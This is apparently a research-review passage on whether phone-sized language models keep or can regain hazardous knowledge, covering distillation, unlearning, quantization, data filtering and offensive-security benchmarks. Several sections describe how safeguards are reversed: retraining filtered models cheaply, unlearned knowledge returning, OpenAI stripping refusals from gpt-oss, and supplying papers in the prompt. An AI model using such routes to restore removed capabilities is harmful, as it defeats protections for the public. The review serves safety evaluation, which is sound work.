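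The researchers would test each student on every fact without giving multiple-choice options, and sort the answers by the teacher's confidence. They would need thousands of facts to detect a difference as small as the one on TriviaQA. They would also have to test the students before and after training them as assistants, since that stage changed He and colleagues' result. They would then have to repeat the experiment with a much larger teacher. To check whether the findings hold outside invented data, they would use a second set of questions from a real but harmless field, such as watch repair.

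The facts missing from the students' training documents matter most in practice. A company might filter hazardous papers out of a small model's training text but distil the model from a large one that was trained on them. If the teacher's probabilities can pass on a fact that the text leaves out, the filter will not fully keep hazardous knowledge out of the small model.

### Distilling from a teacher that has lost a topic

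The company could avoid such a leak by removing the knowledge from the teacher first. Existing unlearning methods mostly hide knowledge rather than erase it, and a little further training brings it back. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this hidden knowledge passes to a student.

Lee and colleagues trained a model of 100 million parameters on equal amounts of English and Korean, then used unlearning to suppress its Korean. They used this model as the teacher to train a student of the same size, starting from random parameters. The student learned English but not Korean. They then trained both models on Korean text to compare how quickly they learned it. The student learned much more slowly than the teacher, and in some cases about as slowly as a model that had never been trained on Korean.

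Suppressing multiplication and division in a model that could also add and subtract gave similar results. The student was less resistant to relearning when the unlearning method had worked poorly on the teacher, which still got 6.8% of the multiplication and division problems right.

Starting from random parameters was essential. In another experiment, Lee and colleagues trained a model that knew Korean to imitate one that had never learned it. The two models' outputs became almost identical, but the imitating model still relearned Korean quickly because its knowledge had remained in its parameters. A new student has only the teacher's outputs to learn from.

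The students in these experiments were far smaller than the models that run on phones, and a whole language is very different from scattered rare facts. Lee and colleagues also ran a WMDP test on Google's Gemma 2 2B. Training a new student from scratch would have cost too much, so they suppressed the hazardous material, damaged the model by shrinking the values of all its parameters by a quarter, and repaired it by distillation from the suppressed version. The result was harder to retrain on the biology and cyber material than a model that had only been through unlearning. Its MMLU score was 4.88% lower on average, which they attribute to the small amount of text used for the repair. Because this student was a damaged copy of the original, some of the hazardous knowledge may have survived in its parameters.

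A company that used this approach for a phone-sized model would also have to filter the student's training text if it combined distillation with ordinary training, as developers prefer to do. Lee and colleagues trained their student models only on the teacher's probabilities, so the students could process Korean text without learning Korean. A student that also trains on the actual next token would learn from the text itself.

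Refusal training differs from unlearning because it can leave a model's knowledge intact. A teacher that declines dangerous requests may still predict the next word of a scientific paper well, and logit distillation on such papers would train the student to match those predictions. Training a large model to refuse therefore does not guarantee that small models distilled from it will lack its knowledge.

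## Whether low-bit compression erases rare facts

Quantization, which stores each parameter in fewer bits, may damage what a small model learned from text or from a teacher model. One claim is that it erases rare facts first, because they leave only faint traces in the parameters. Compression would then remove some of the specialist detail that makes a model a concern. The opposing claim is that long reasoning degrades first, because small errors add up over thousands of tokens. In that case the model would keep the details but get worse at using them.

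### Scale, round, restore

The simplest method rounds a group of parameters to evenly spaced values. Suppose a group contains 0.70, −0.33, 0.12 and 0.04, and each must fit in 4 bits.

1. **Scale.** Four bits have room for the whole numbers from −7 to 7. Dividing the largest parameter, 0.70, by 7 gives a step of 0.10.
2. **Round.** Each parameter is divided by the step and rounded to the nearest whole number. The file stores these whole numbers and the step.
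3. **Restore.** When the model runs, the phone multiplies each whole number by the step.

The difference between the restored number and the original is the error. In symbols, for *b* bits,

*s* = max|*w*| / (2ᵇ⁻¹ − 1), and restored *w* = *s* × round(*w* / *s*),

where *w* is a parameter and *s* is the step. The table shows the same group at 4 bits and at 2 bits, where only −1, 0 and 1 are available and the step grows to 0.70.

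| Original | Stored, 4 bits | Restored | Error | Stored, 2 bits | Restored | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 7 | 0.70 | 0 | 1 | 0.70 | 0 |
| −0.33 | −3 | −0.30 | 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 0.12 | 1 | 0.10 | −0.02 | 0 | 0 | −0.12 |
| 0.04 | 0 | 0 | −0.04 | 0 | 0 | −0.04 |

At 2 bits, three of the four parameters round to zero because the largest one sets the step for the whole group. Developers therefore use small groups, often of 128 parameters or fewer, each with its own step. A 16-bit step shared by 128 parameters adds an eighth of a bit to each, which would account for the 1.125 bits per parameter in the 1-bit version of Bonsai 27B.

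Better methods for compressing a finished model round its numbers jointly rather than one at a time. GPTQ, the most widely used, runs sample text through the model and chooses rounded values that keep each layer's output close to the original. But training is already over, so the remaining errors can't be trained away.

In quantization-aware training, which Apple and Google use, the training program makes each prediction with rounded parameters, then updates a more precise copy of them that it keeps until training ends. If rounding a parameter to zero damages a prediction, training can raise that parameter to the next allowed value or change others to compensate. This matters most at 2 bits, where rounding errors are too large to ignore. Nearly all the experiments below compressed finished models, so they are a poor guide to models like Apple's 2-bit on-device model of 2025.

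### What the size of the file rules out

A file can't contain more information than it has bits. A model with three billion parameters, stored at 2 bits each, takes up 6 billion bits, or 750 MB. A model this size can hold an estimated 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, which is also 6 billion bits. A 2-bit model that stored that many facts would have no room for grammar, arithmetic or anything else. At 4 bits per parameter, the file has 12 billion bits, so the same facts would take up half of it.

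The capacity estimate comes from models trained only on heavily repeated facts, so it is an upper limit and doesn't predict how much a real model keeps. An ordinary model has learned far fewer rare facts than those models and may fit them into a 2-bit file with room to spare. But careless rounding can ruin a model even when its file is much larger than the estimate requires.

Allen-Zhu and Li trained models at 16 bits on their invented biographies, then compressed them with GPTQ. At 8 bits, the models still held 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, a quarter of what the file could contain. At 4 bits, capacity fell to 0.7 bits per parameter, or 2.1 billion bits in a model with 3 billion parameters. They suggest that good 4-bit models may need rounding during training.

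The models that lost about two-thirds of their capacity had been packed as full as possible. They also seemed to store facts with little redundancy, since removing the last layer could destroy much more than that layer's share of the knowledge. Models trained on ordinary text probably have more slack, so compression may erase less of what they know. Even at 0.7 bits per parameter, the 5 million bits assumed earlier for all of old-watch repair would take up only about 0.2% of a three-billion-parameter model's capacity.

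### Rare facts after compression

*QuantiBias* (2026) makes a theoretical argument about behaviours that also applies naturally to rare facts. Rounding errors are about the same size throughout a group, so they do the most damage to weak signals, and training produces only weak signals for whatever it rarely reinforces. In the example above, the smallest parameter was the first to disappear. But a fact usually depends on many parameters, so the argument needs testing.

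The clearest evidence that low-bit compression erases rare facts comes from models close to phone size. In *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026) asked four models with roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters the same 2,000 trivia questions before and after 4-bit rounding. They considered an answer more obscure if fewer of the other three models knew it. Each model lost 43% to 51% of the correct answers that no other model had given. Three models lost 6% to 9% of the answers that all the others knew, and the smallest lost 19%.

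An answer that only one model gets right may be a lucky guess, which any disturbance could undo. Sathyanarayanan and Xu checked for this by comparing answers the models had been about equally confident in, and the gap remained. A more serious limitation is that they mainly rounded activations, the temporary numbers a model calculates as it reads, rather than the parameters it stores. Rounding the parameters to 4 bits as well lowered scores on TriviaQA, one of the two question sets, by another 1 to 7 points.

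Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026), in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, found the opposite pattern when they compressed only the parameters. They tested three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters on PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions, which they divided into thirds by the subject's Wikipedia page views. The models were more accurate on popular subjects both before and after mild compression, but in nearly every setting they kept a larger share of their original accuracy on the obscure third. At 4 bits the differences were small, and with three common methods each third's share stayed within 5.3 points of the overall figure.

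The two results may conflict less than they seem to. Page views measure how well known a subject is, but a well-known subject can have obscure facts. Correct answers about obscure subjects are also more likely to be guesses, such as naming the likeliest country for a town with a Spanish name, and a compressed model can still guess. On a second set of questions, Wu and colleagues found the advantage for obscure subjects much less consistently. Their study is good evidence against a general rule that compression erases rare knowledge first, but it doesn't show that rare facts are more likely to survive.

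Model size also seems to matter. *Through a Compressed Lens* (2025) covers factual recall in models of 7 to 14 billion parameters compressed to 8 and 4 bits. *Saying, Not Knowing* (Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak, 2026) summarizes the losses as modest, but larger in the smaller model of a family and on facts that were already difficult for the original model.

Singh and colleagues asked 27 downloadable models to define 429 rare English words, such as "gasconade" and "recondite", at several levels of compression, down to about 2.6 bits. Standard 4-bit compression caused no significant loss in any model with at least a billion parameters. The table shows the percentage of words that models of 3 to 4 billion parameters defined correctly at 16 bits and at about 2.6 bits.

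| Model | Parameters (billions) | 16 bits | About 2.6 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 3B | 3.0 | 92 | 90 |
| Granite 4.0 H 3B | 3.0 | 90 | 82 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 3.1 | 89 | 0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.2 | 89 | 77 |
| Phi-3 | 3.8 | 92 | 3 |
| Phi-3.5 | 3.8 | 94 | 2 |
| Phi-4-mini | 3.8 | 91 | 52 |
| Qwen3 4B | 4.0 | 90 | 81 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 4.0 | 91 | 83 |

Five of the nine models kept most of their definitions. Three others stopped working altogether, so their scores aren't evidence about rare words in particular. Singh and colleagues couldn't tell whether those three models can't be compressed this far or someone had made the files badly.

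In models with fewer than two billion parameters, the damage was larger and fell mainly on rare words. These models lost 20% to 67% of their definitions at about 2.6 bits. The loss was greater for rare words than for common ones in all eight models, though the difference was statistically significant in only six. The smallest model, with 350 million parameters, lost 47% of its definitions of rare words at 3 bits and almost none of its definitions of common ones.

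A user might not notice this kind of loss. At 16 bits, Granite 4.0 H 1B correctly defined a dirge as a mournful song. At about 2.6 bits, it no longer recognised the word, but when asked to use it, it wrote "We decided to take a dirge through Europe". A developer could miss the loss too, because the usual check is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text. Compression raised perplexity by nearly the same amount in two models (45% and 48%), yet one lost 4% of its definitions and the other lost 44%.

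These results for definitions may understate the damage to rare technical facts, because even a rare dictionary word appears in many more documents than the lift angle of an obscure watch movement.

### Facts in lookup tables

Some new large models store part of what they know in lookup tables, with rows for short sequences of tokens. Han, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *N-Gram Memories at Two Bits*, compressed only these tables. Removing the table from DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash cut its PopQA score from 44.2% to 20.9% but barely affected its score on school mathematics problems, so the table evidently holds many facts. With the table stored at 2 bits, the model's PopQA score was 43.7%.

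At 1 bit, rare facts clearly suffered more than common ones. *Let the Gate Decide* (2026) reports that DeepSeek lost 6.2 points on questions about the least popular quarter of subjects and 1.5 points on the most popular quarter. If the simpler lookup tables in Google's much smaller Gemma models behave the same way, Google could compress them to 2 bits without losing many of the facts they store.

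### Reasoning after compression

A factual answer may be only a few tokens long, while a hard mathematics problem can take tens of thousands, so rounding errors have far more chances to spoil the solution.

In *Task-Stratified Knowledge Scaling Laws for Post-Training Quantized Large Language Models*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2025) compared recall and reasoning in the same compressed models. They used GPTQ on Alibaba's Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and fitted a formula to the scores:

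−ln(accuracy) = *A* × *N*^α × (log₂ *B*)^β × (log₂ *C*)^γ × *G*^δ

Accuracy here is corrected for guessing. *N* is the number of parameters, *B* the number of bits, *C* the amount of sample text and *G* the group size. The other symbols are constants fitted separately for each kind of task. A more negative β means the score depends more on the number of bits. β was −0.96 for recall and −1.36 for reasoning.

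By this formula, going from 4 bits to 3 lowers a score of 50% to about 42% in recall and 39% in reasoning. For Meta's Llama 3 models, the difference is negligible, with recall falling to about 37% and reasoning to about 36%. The categories also overlap, since several of the "reasoning" tests consist of multiple-choice science questions that need a fair amount of knowledge.

Compression lowers scores more on harder tests. *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (2026) reports that reasoning scores fell more than general ones at 4 bits, and that the gap widened at 3 bits. Qwen3-4B, a phone-sized model, dropped sharply on the 2025 AIME mathematics contest at 4 bits. But the general tests were multiple-choice, so these results don't compare reasoning with free recall. An early study of Llama 3, *Quantization Meets Reasoning* (2025), found that two common methods lowered accuracy on a set of competition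 mathematics problems by 11% on average and 32% at worst.

Some studies find a loss at 4 bits, but *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025) concludes that models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, can keep their full accuracy with 4-bit parameters if the activations stay at 16 bits. It found significant risks to accuracy below 4 bits. Compression harms small models most. Singh and colleagues cite an evaluation in which going from about 5 bits to 3 cut a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on school mathematics from 59.1% to 46.5%, while a 14-billion-parameter model stayed at 89%.

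Lost reasoning may also be easier to repair than lost facts. A second paper titled *Quantization Meets Reasoning* (2025) reports that a little further training returned compressed models to their original level in mathematics. Practice problems can restore a general skill, but they won't restore a specific forgotten fact, such as a part number.

### Which goes first at each bit width

Little evidence suggests that compression to 8 bits erases facts or weakens reasoning. Allen-Zhu and Li found no loss in models' capacity to store facts, and *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* reports no loss of reasoning.

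The evidence at 4 bits is mixed. The best evidence that rare facts are lost first comes from rounding activations, and Wu and colleagues found no such pattern when they rounded only parameters. Reasoning performance fell sharply in some small models and not at all in others. The method and model matter more than whether the task is recall or reasoning. A well-made 4-bit model probably keeps most of its rare facts, so a developer shouldn't rely on compression to remove hazardous knowledge. Where the 16-bit parameters are also public, as with Gemma 4, anyone can download those instead.

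At 3 bits, there is stronger evidence that compression harms reasoning before it erases rare facts. Most models with more than a billion parameters lost few or none of their rare definitions, while scores on difficult mathematics fell further. Among the exceptions, Qwen2.5 3B still wrote fluent English but lost 47% of its definitions.

At 2 bits, how much a model still recalls depends on its size. Zhou and colleagues found that Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters could keep much of their recall if the groups were small and there was enough sample text, but their reasoning failed at every setting. Below 2 billion parameters, both recall and reasoning collapsed. Singh and colleagues compressed models of that size slightly less, and most could still write, though they lost rare words before common ones. Recall also depends on the compression method. Wu and colleagues found that three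 common methods cut Llama 3.1 8B's PopQA score from 26% to below 2%, while AQLM, which is designed for very low bit widths, lowered it only to 12%.

### A larger model in the same memory

A developer with a fixed amount of memory can fill it with a small model at high precision or a larger one at low precision. Allen-Zhu and Li's figures allow a rough comparison of the two for 3 GB, assuming every parameter uses the same number of bits.

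| Bits per parameter | Parameters that fit | Factual capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.5 billion | 3.0 billion bits |
| 8 | 3 billion | 6.0 billion bits |
| 4 | 6 billion | 4.2 billion bits |

By this estimate, 8 bits is the best choice, but even the 4-bit model can hold more than the 16-bit one. Better compression, or rounding the weights during training, could make 4 bits or fewer the best choice.

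Finished models show the same advantage. In Sathyanarayanan and Xu's tests, Qwen3-4B with 4-bit parameters, which take up about 2 GB, answered 38.5% of the TriviaQA questions correctly, compared with 35.5% for Qwen3-1.7B at 16 bits, which takes up about 3.4 GB. The larger model scored higher even though its activations were also at 4 bits.

The larger model's advantage can disappear at lower precision. Llama 3.2 3B defined 77% of Singh and colleagues' rare words at about 2.6 bits. Llama 3.2 1B defined 82% at 16 bits and showed no significant loss at 4 bits, where its file is smaller than the 3B model's at 2.6 bits. File size is therefore a useful check on parameter count when assessing a phone-sized model. The 1-bit version of Bonsai 27B contains about 30 billion bits, nearly twice as many as a four-billion-parameter model at 4 bits. It could hold more rare facts than that model, but far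 fewer than its 27 billion parameters would suggest.

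## Whether missing knowledge can be restored or looked up

A small model may lack a fact because its maker filtered it out, it appeared too rarely in training, or it didn't survive distillation or compression. The gap matters only while it lasts, and anyone who has the weights can try to close it by training the model on the missing material, or can paste the material into the prompt instead.

### Further training on one field

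Continued pretraining works the same way as the original pretraining, except that it starts from a finished model instead of random parameters and uses text mostly from one field. *Synthetic continued pretraining* (Yang, Band and colleagues, 2024) lists earlier projects in medicine and law that used between 15 billion and 520 billion tokens.

Much less text can have a measurable effect. For *The Data Efficiency Frontier of Financial Foundation Models* (2025), Jesse Ponnock trained Llama 3.2 1B and 3B on 400 million tokens of American company filings, which took under ten hours per model on a single data-centre chip. Both models got better at predicting such filings, with most of the improvement in the first 200 million tokens. They did not get worse at predicting Wikipedia text.

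However, a model can get better at predicting a field's text without learning many of its facts. After this kind of training halved its perplexity on medical text, the 0.1-billion-parameter model in *MedLLM* (2026) scored 27.9% on a medical exam with four options per question, barely better than guessing. *Mecellem Models* (2026) reports that Qwen3 1.7B's perplexity on Turkish legal texts fell by about 30% or more, but this doesn't show how much law the model learned.

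Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, measured style and knowledge separately. They trained eight Qwen models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on 9.5 billion tokens of German medical text and tested each at 18 points during training. Multiple-choice exams measured knowledge, and another model rated the quality of longer written answers. The ratings reached 90% of their eventual gain after a median of 1.7 billion tokens, compared with 3.5 billion for exam scores. With so few models, the difference could be due to chance, but the models' word choice also settled early. Doll and colleagues warn that a briefly trained model can sound authoritative while lacking the facts.

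The gains in knowledge were modest. One of the smallest models scored slightly lower on the exam than it had originally. The adapted Qwen3 4B and 8B each reached more than 92% of the accuracy of the next larger Qwen3 model, which had no extra medical training. Doll and colleagues conclude that someone who needs precise facts would probably do better to give the model reference material.

Malaquias Junior, Pires and colleagues (2025), in *The interplay between domain specialization and model size*, got more encouraging results. They trained Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on Portuguese web pages about law, medicine or accounting, with 8.4 billion tokens for each field. Using the same computing power, they trained comparison models on 58 billion tokens of unselected Portuguese text. At every size, the specialised models did better on Brazilian professional exams. They measured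 the probability that a model gave to the correct option, so the results show better recognition but not necessarily better recall.

Training on one field can also overwrite what a model knew before. *EvoLM* (2025) reports that one-billion-parameter models gradually got worse at general tasks as they trained on up to 50 billion tokens from one field. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) found that small models can lose up to 80% of their progress from pretraining, while larger ones lose less. It also found that mixing in as little as 1% of the original training data limits the damage. *WisdomInterrogatory (LuWen)* (2026) took a more cautious approach, using 80% general text to train a Chinese legal model. Doll and colleagues blended each trained model with its original version and saw no severe forgetting.

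Forgetting is therefore manageable, and someone who wants a model for one narrow job may not care about it. But training on a field's text late does seem to work less well than training on it early. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) reports that models benefit from seeing a field's text during their original pretraining, and that continued pretraining didn't make up for its absence, no matter how much general text the researchers mixed in.

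### Why one statement of a fact is not enough

A model that reads the sentence "This movement has a lift angle of 44 degrees" a thousand times may learn only that "44" follows those words. It may then fail to produce the number when a watch repairer asks what to enter into the timing machine, because the question shares almost no words with the sentence. If the model instead reads the fact in a service sheet, a forum reply and a worked example, the wording around "44" varies but the link between the movement and its lift angle stays the same, so training strengthens that link.

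Experiments support this explanation. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) compares models trained on one repeated sentence with models trained on varied restatements and questions. Repetition was enough for simple recall. Varied examples consistently helped a model apply a fact or combine it with another, while even much more repetition did not. Models may not need much variety, since *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) credits Allen-Zhu and Li with finding that five versions of a fact are enough.

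A small literature is hard to teach to a model because each fact may appear only once. Yang and colleagues studied this problem using 265 articles and short books, totaling about 1.3 million tokens. Llama 3 8B correctly answered 39.5% of multiple-choice questions about them without seeing the text. Training on the originals was ineffective, and training on simple paraphrases soon stopped helping. They then had a larger model write 455 million tokens of text discussing the articles and books from many angles. After training on this text, Llama 3 8B scored 56.2%.

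Training gave the model 80% of the improvement it would have got from having the books available during the test. The training used about 350 times as much text as the books contain, so for a small literature it is usually much easier to look facts up than to train a model to remember them.

### Models that never read the material

The main evidence on hazardous topics comes from O'Brien and colleagues, who trained several models of the same design from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters and on 550 billion tokens. One model trained on unfiltered text, and the others on text from which the researchers had removed documents about dual-use biology, meaning biology with both legitimate and harmful uses.

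The filter searched documents for telltale terms. The strictest version dropped every document that contained enough of them, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9% in a shorter final stage. A milder version used a small classifier to check the flagged documents in the final stage, and dropped only about 5% there. Other text replaced the removed documents. Running the filter took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train a model.

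The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension. They also did well on ordinary high-school and college biology, where an imprecise filter could easily have hurt performance. But they scored no better than chance on the cloze version of WMDP's biology questions.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of related scientific text for up to 10,000 more steps (each step adjusts the parameters once). Most earlier safeguards had been added to finished models, and a few hundred steps or fewer could undo them. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much training as the best of these safeguards.

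Training on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly restored biology knowledge that a safeguard had only suppressed, but it had no such effect on the filtered models, which lacked that knowledge. A company that adapts a filtered model to its own documents is therefore unlikely to teach it the missing knowledge by accident.

These models were weaker than commercial ones of the same size. O'Brien and colleagues also acknowledge that a different method might have recovered the knowledge more efficiently, so a skilled attacker could do at least as well as they did.

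### Strong resistance at a low price

Critics accept that filtering works better than earlier safeguards but point out that it is cheap to attack. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that one of O'Brien and colleagues' training runs would cost about $50 in rented computing. They conclude that anyone with suitable text could reverse the safeguard for less than $100.

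O'Brien and colleagues concede that 300 million tokens "is not a very large amount", and that someone able to run a hundred steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. They think obtaining good text to train on is harder. Based on what WMDP cost to develop, they suggest that a dataset for restoring the knowledge could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help. Maiwald and colleagues agree that such a dataset may not be available, and that some people lack the skill to train a model.

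It is also unclear whether $50 is enough for a full recovery. Maiwald and colleagues treat 10,000 steps as enough to restore the lost performance. *The Open-Weight Problem*, an explainer for policy readers, describes the same models as still performing well below the unfiltered one after 300 million tokens. If that description is right, the $50 run recovered only part of what filtering had removed, and the cost of recovering the rest is unknown.

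Maiwald and colleagues' own experiments support the critics. They studied protein language models, which learn from the sequences of building blocks in proteins instead of from words. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made the models worse at tasks involving those proteins. Further training on the missing data restored nearly all of the lost performance, at a cost of $47 to $79 for the largest, three-billion-parameter model and less for smaller ones. But these models learn patterns in sequences, so the result may not apply to individual facts learned from text.

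Glarou and Jaggi found even less resistance in language models, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a hazardous field. For *DETER* (2026), they trained models of up to about one billion parameters on data with medical documents filtered out. They then measured how much medical text each model had to be trained on before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. They also tested adding two methods to filtering: unlearning after training, and suppression during pretraining, which regularly pushed the model away from correct predictions on medical documents. The table shows the results in thousands of tokens.

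| Parameters (millions) | Filtering alone | Filtering, then unlearning | Filtering plus suppression during pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 | 130 | 170 | 390 |
| 224 | 120 | 170 | 470 |
| 521 | 120 | 160 | 1,580 |
| 1,030 | 100 | 150 | 2,090 |

The largest filtered model caught up after 100,000 tokens, about one three-thousandth of what O'Brien and colleagues used. The two results are compatible because one study measured how well models predicted medical text, while O'Brien and colleagues tested whether models could answer questions. A model can get much better at predicting medical text by picking up vocabulary and style, which Doll and colleagues found that models learn before facts.

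Suppression during pretraining made the largest model about 20 times harder to restore. It had little effect on the model's performance on general text but made it somewhat worse at biology. Yet one data-centre chip can process even two million tokens in less than a minute. The computation required is therefore a weak barrier for models of this size, and any protection from filtering has to come from the difficulty of collecting the right text and telling whether the retrained model's answers are correct.

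### Looking facts up instead

Someone who has already collected the right papers may be able to put them in the prompt instead of training a model on them. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. A language model wrote the questions to be hard for a non-expert alone but easy with the abstract. When the prompt included the abstract, both the filtered models and the unfiltered one answered well, so the filtered models could still understand text containing the facts that filtering had removed.

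A safeguard called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of chosen topics, did stop models from using the abstracts. Combining it with filtering protected against more kinds of attack than either did alone. But no model withstood an attack that first trained it further and then supplied the abstract with each question.

O'Brien and colleagues reply in a footnote that a person who can search for the passage could read it themselves, so the model would add little. That is a good answer for their own test, in which the abstract made the questions easy for anyone. It is less convincing when the person doesn't know which paper to look for, can't understand it, or has to combine several. The open-book test did not cover these cases, which are the ones that concern people who think reasoning matters more than stored facts.

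A phone can look things up without an internet connection. A service sheet of 1,000 words takes up about 6 KB as plain text, so 100,000 of them would need roughly 600 MB, less than most phone-sized models. The phone would also need a way to find the right sheet, and the model would have to read it correctly. Still, storing a fact as text uses none of the model's limited capacity, and compressing the model doesn't alter the text.

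Knowledge in a model's parameters still helps when the model can look things up. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, when both models had access to the books, the one they had trained on material about the books did better than the original. A small model that knows little about a field may therefore make poorer use of its literature, even if every relevant page is stored on the phone.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

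Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous someone could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes training the model to stop refusing requests and to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI assumed an attacker with considerable expertise and at least a million dollars for computing, and did not release the resulting models.

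OpenAI researchers compared the modified gpt-oss models with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" level of risk. In biology, a model reaches that level if it could give beginners meaningful help in creating known threats. The modified gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and scored lower on the others. On SecureBio's tests, the two were about equal on average. In cybersecurity, the extra training made little difference, and the model did no better than o3 on any test. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that the modified models did not reach the High level in either field.

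Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and letting the model browse the web. This fits the open-book result, since browsing supplies facts without storing them in the model. Tests of a model that refuses or lacks web access can therefore greatly understate what its owner could get from it.

The study provides less evidence on whether training can restore missing facts. Wallace and colleagues relied mainly on reinforcement learning, and they acknowledge that further pretraining might have added knowledge that their method didn't. OpenAI had filtered hazardous material out of gpt-oss's pretraining text and roughly halved some other biology data. Even so, the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model whose makers had not halved that data. Halving a model's exposure to a field evidently has much less effect than removing the field from its training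 data.

Gpt-oss-120b is also about thirty times the size of a phone-sized model. Models far more capable than o3 have since appeared. Wallace and colleagues warn that even small open models could eventually reach the High level if progress continues.

### Never learned, suppressed or lost in shrinking

How easily a model's missing knowledge can be restored depends on why it is missing. Wallace and colleagues removed nearly all of gpt-oss's refusals without reducing its general ability, and knowledge hidden by unlearning also returns quickly.

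Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, compared suppressed knowledge with knowledge that models had never learned. Like Glarou and Jaggi, they used medicine as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge. They trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters and measured how much medical text each needed to match an unfiltered model's predictions. A model that had learned medicine and then gone through unlearning needed one-thirteenth as much text as a model trained with individual medical words and phrases hidden throughout. The gap was smaller when whole medical documents had been removed instead, probably because medical passages remained in documents about other subjects. The unlearned model needed two-thirds as much text in that comparison. A filter therefore has to be thorough to give much more protection than unlearning.

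None of these experiments covers knowledge lost when a model is shrunk, though shrinking is the usual reason a phone-sized model lacks knowledge that a larger one has. Whether that knowledge can be restored probably depends on how the maker shrank the model. A student model that starts from random parameters and never learns a fact from its teacher is much like any other model that never learned it. Lee and colleagues' results support this comparison, since their students learned Korean slowly after training under a teacher that had unlearned it. Quantization only rounds parameters that already hold the fact, so it may leave traces that make the fact easier to relearn. If the maker cut parts out of a larger model, the difficulty of relearning could fall anywhere between these two cases.

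A small model lacks many rare facts because they appeared too few times in its training data for it to learn them. Further training can repeat those facts, and a narrow field takes up little of even a small model's capacity. The medical and legal results suggest that such training on ordinary text would bring modest gains, and that the model's answers would sound expert well before it had learned the facts.

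## What models under ten billion parameters can do in offensive security

Offensive security means probing computer systems the way an attacker would, often with the owner's permission. The work can involve knowing about threats, spotting flaws in code, telling real flaws from harmless code that resembles them, writing short programs, or carrying out long operations in which each step depends on the last. Small models do some of these tasks about as well as large ones and fail almost completely at others.

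### Knowledge questions

Small models do well on multiple-choice questions about security. *DefenderBench* (Zhang, Côté and colleagues, 2025) tested a range of models on 500 such questions about cyber threats and on several practical exercises. On the questions, where guessing would score 25, Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, which has about four billion parameters, scored 71.0, close to GPT-4o's 72.0. The best model scored 78.2. Llama 3.2 scored 58.4 with three billion parameters and 50.6 with one billion.

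Models of three or four billion parameters get much lower scores than these on WMDP's cyber questions, probably because nearly half of the questions require them to interpret code or network traffic.

Training on security material raises scores further, but unevenly. *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (Levi, Ohayon and colleagues, 2026) describes CyberPal 2.0, a family of IBM models for defensive work. The table compares two of them with general-purpose models on three tests.

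| Model | Threat knowledge | Broad security knowledge | Matching flaws to standard categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 61.9 | 87.4 | 50.0 |
| CyberPal 2.0 4B | 69.7 | 87.8 | 81.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 63.1 | 88.5 | 63.3 |
| CyberPal 2.0 8B | 75.2 | 89.9 | 86.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 69.4 | 92.6 | 80.0 |

The four-billion-parameter CyberPal roughly matches a general model thirty times its size on threat knowledge. It improved by far the most at assigning reported flaws to categories, which mostly requires applying one well-documented classification scheme, while its broad security knowledge hardly changed.

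The first two tests are multiple-choice, so they measure recognition rather than free recall. Levi and colleagues also collected 115 open questions from 30 security experts. A grading model consistently preferred CyberPal's answers to those of the comparison models, but the preferred answers weren't necessarily correct.

### Spotting a flaw in given code

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and restricted access to it because of its ability to find and exploit software flaws. The flaws Anthropic showcased included a 17-year-old one in FreeBSD and a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, both free operating systems. Within days, Stanislav Fort reported in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that much cheaper models could recover much of the same analysis. He argues that the system around a model matters more than the model. Fort has a commercial interest in this argument, as he is the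 founder and chief scientist of AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding and fixing flaws.

Fort isolated the faulty FreeBSD function and showed it to eight models. All eight found the flaw, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. That model has about 20 billion parameters in total, though people have described it as tiny because it uses only 3.6 billion for each token. At four bits each, the 20 billion parameters take up about 10 GB, too much for an app on a recent iPhone. No model of known size in Fort's tests was smaller, so the tests provide no direct evidence about phone-sized models.

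The OpenBSD flaw is subtler because finding it takes several steps of arithmetic. Fort graded the answers from A to F. gpt-oss-120b got an A+ for reconstructing the whole argument, while gpt-oss-20b got a C and missed all the main points. Qwen3 32B, which had rated the FreeBSD flaw as critical, rated the OpenBSD code secure and got an F.

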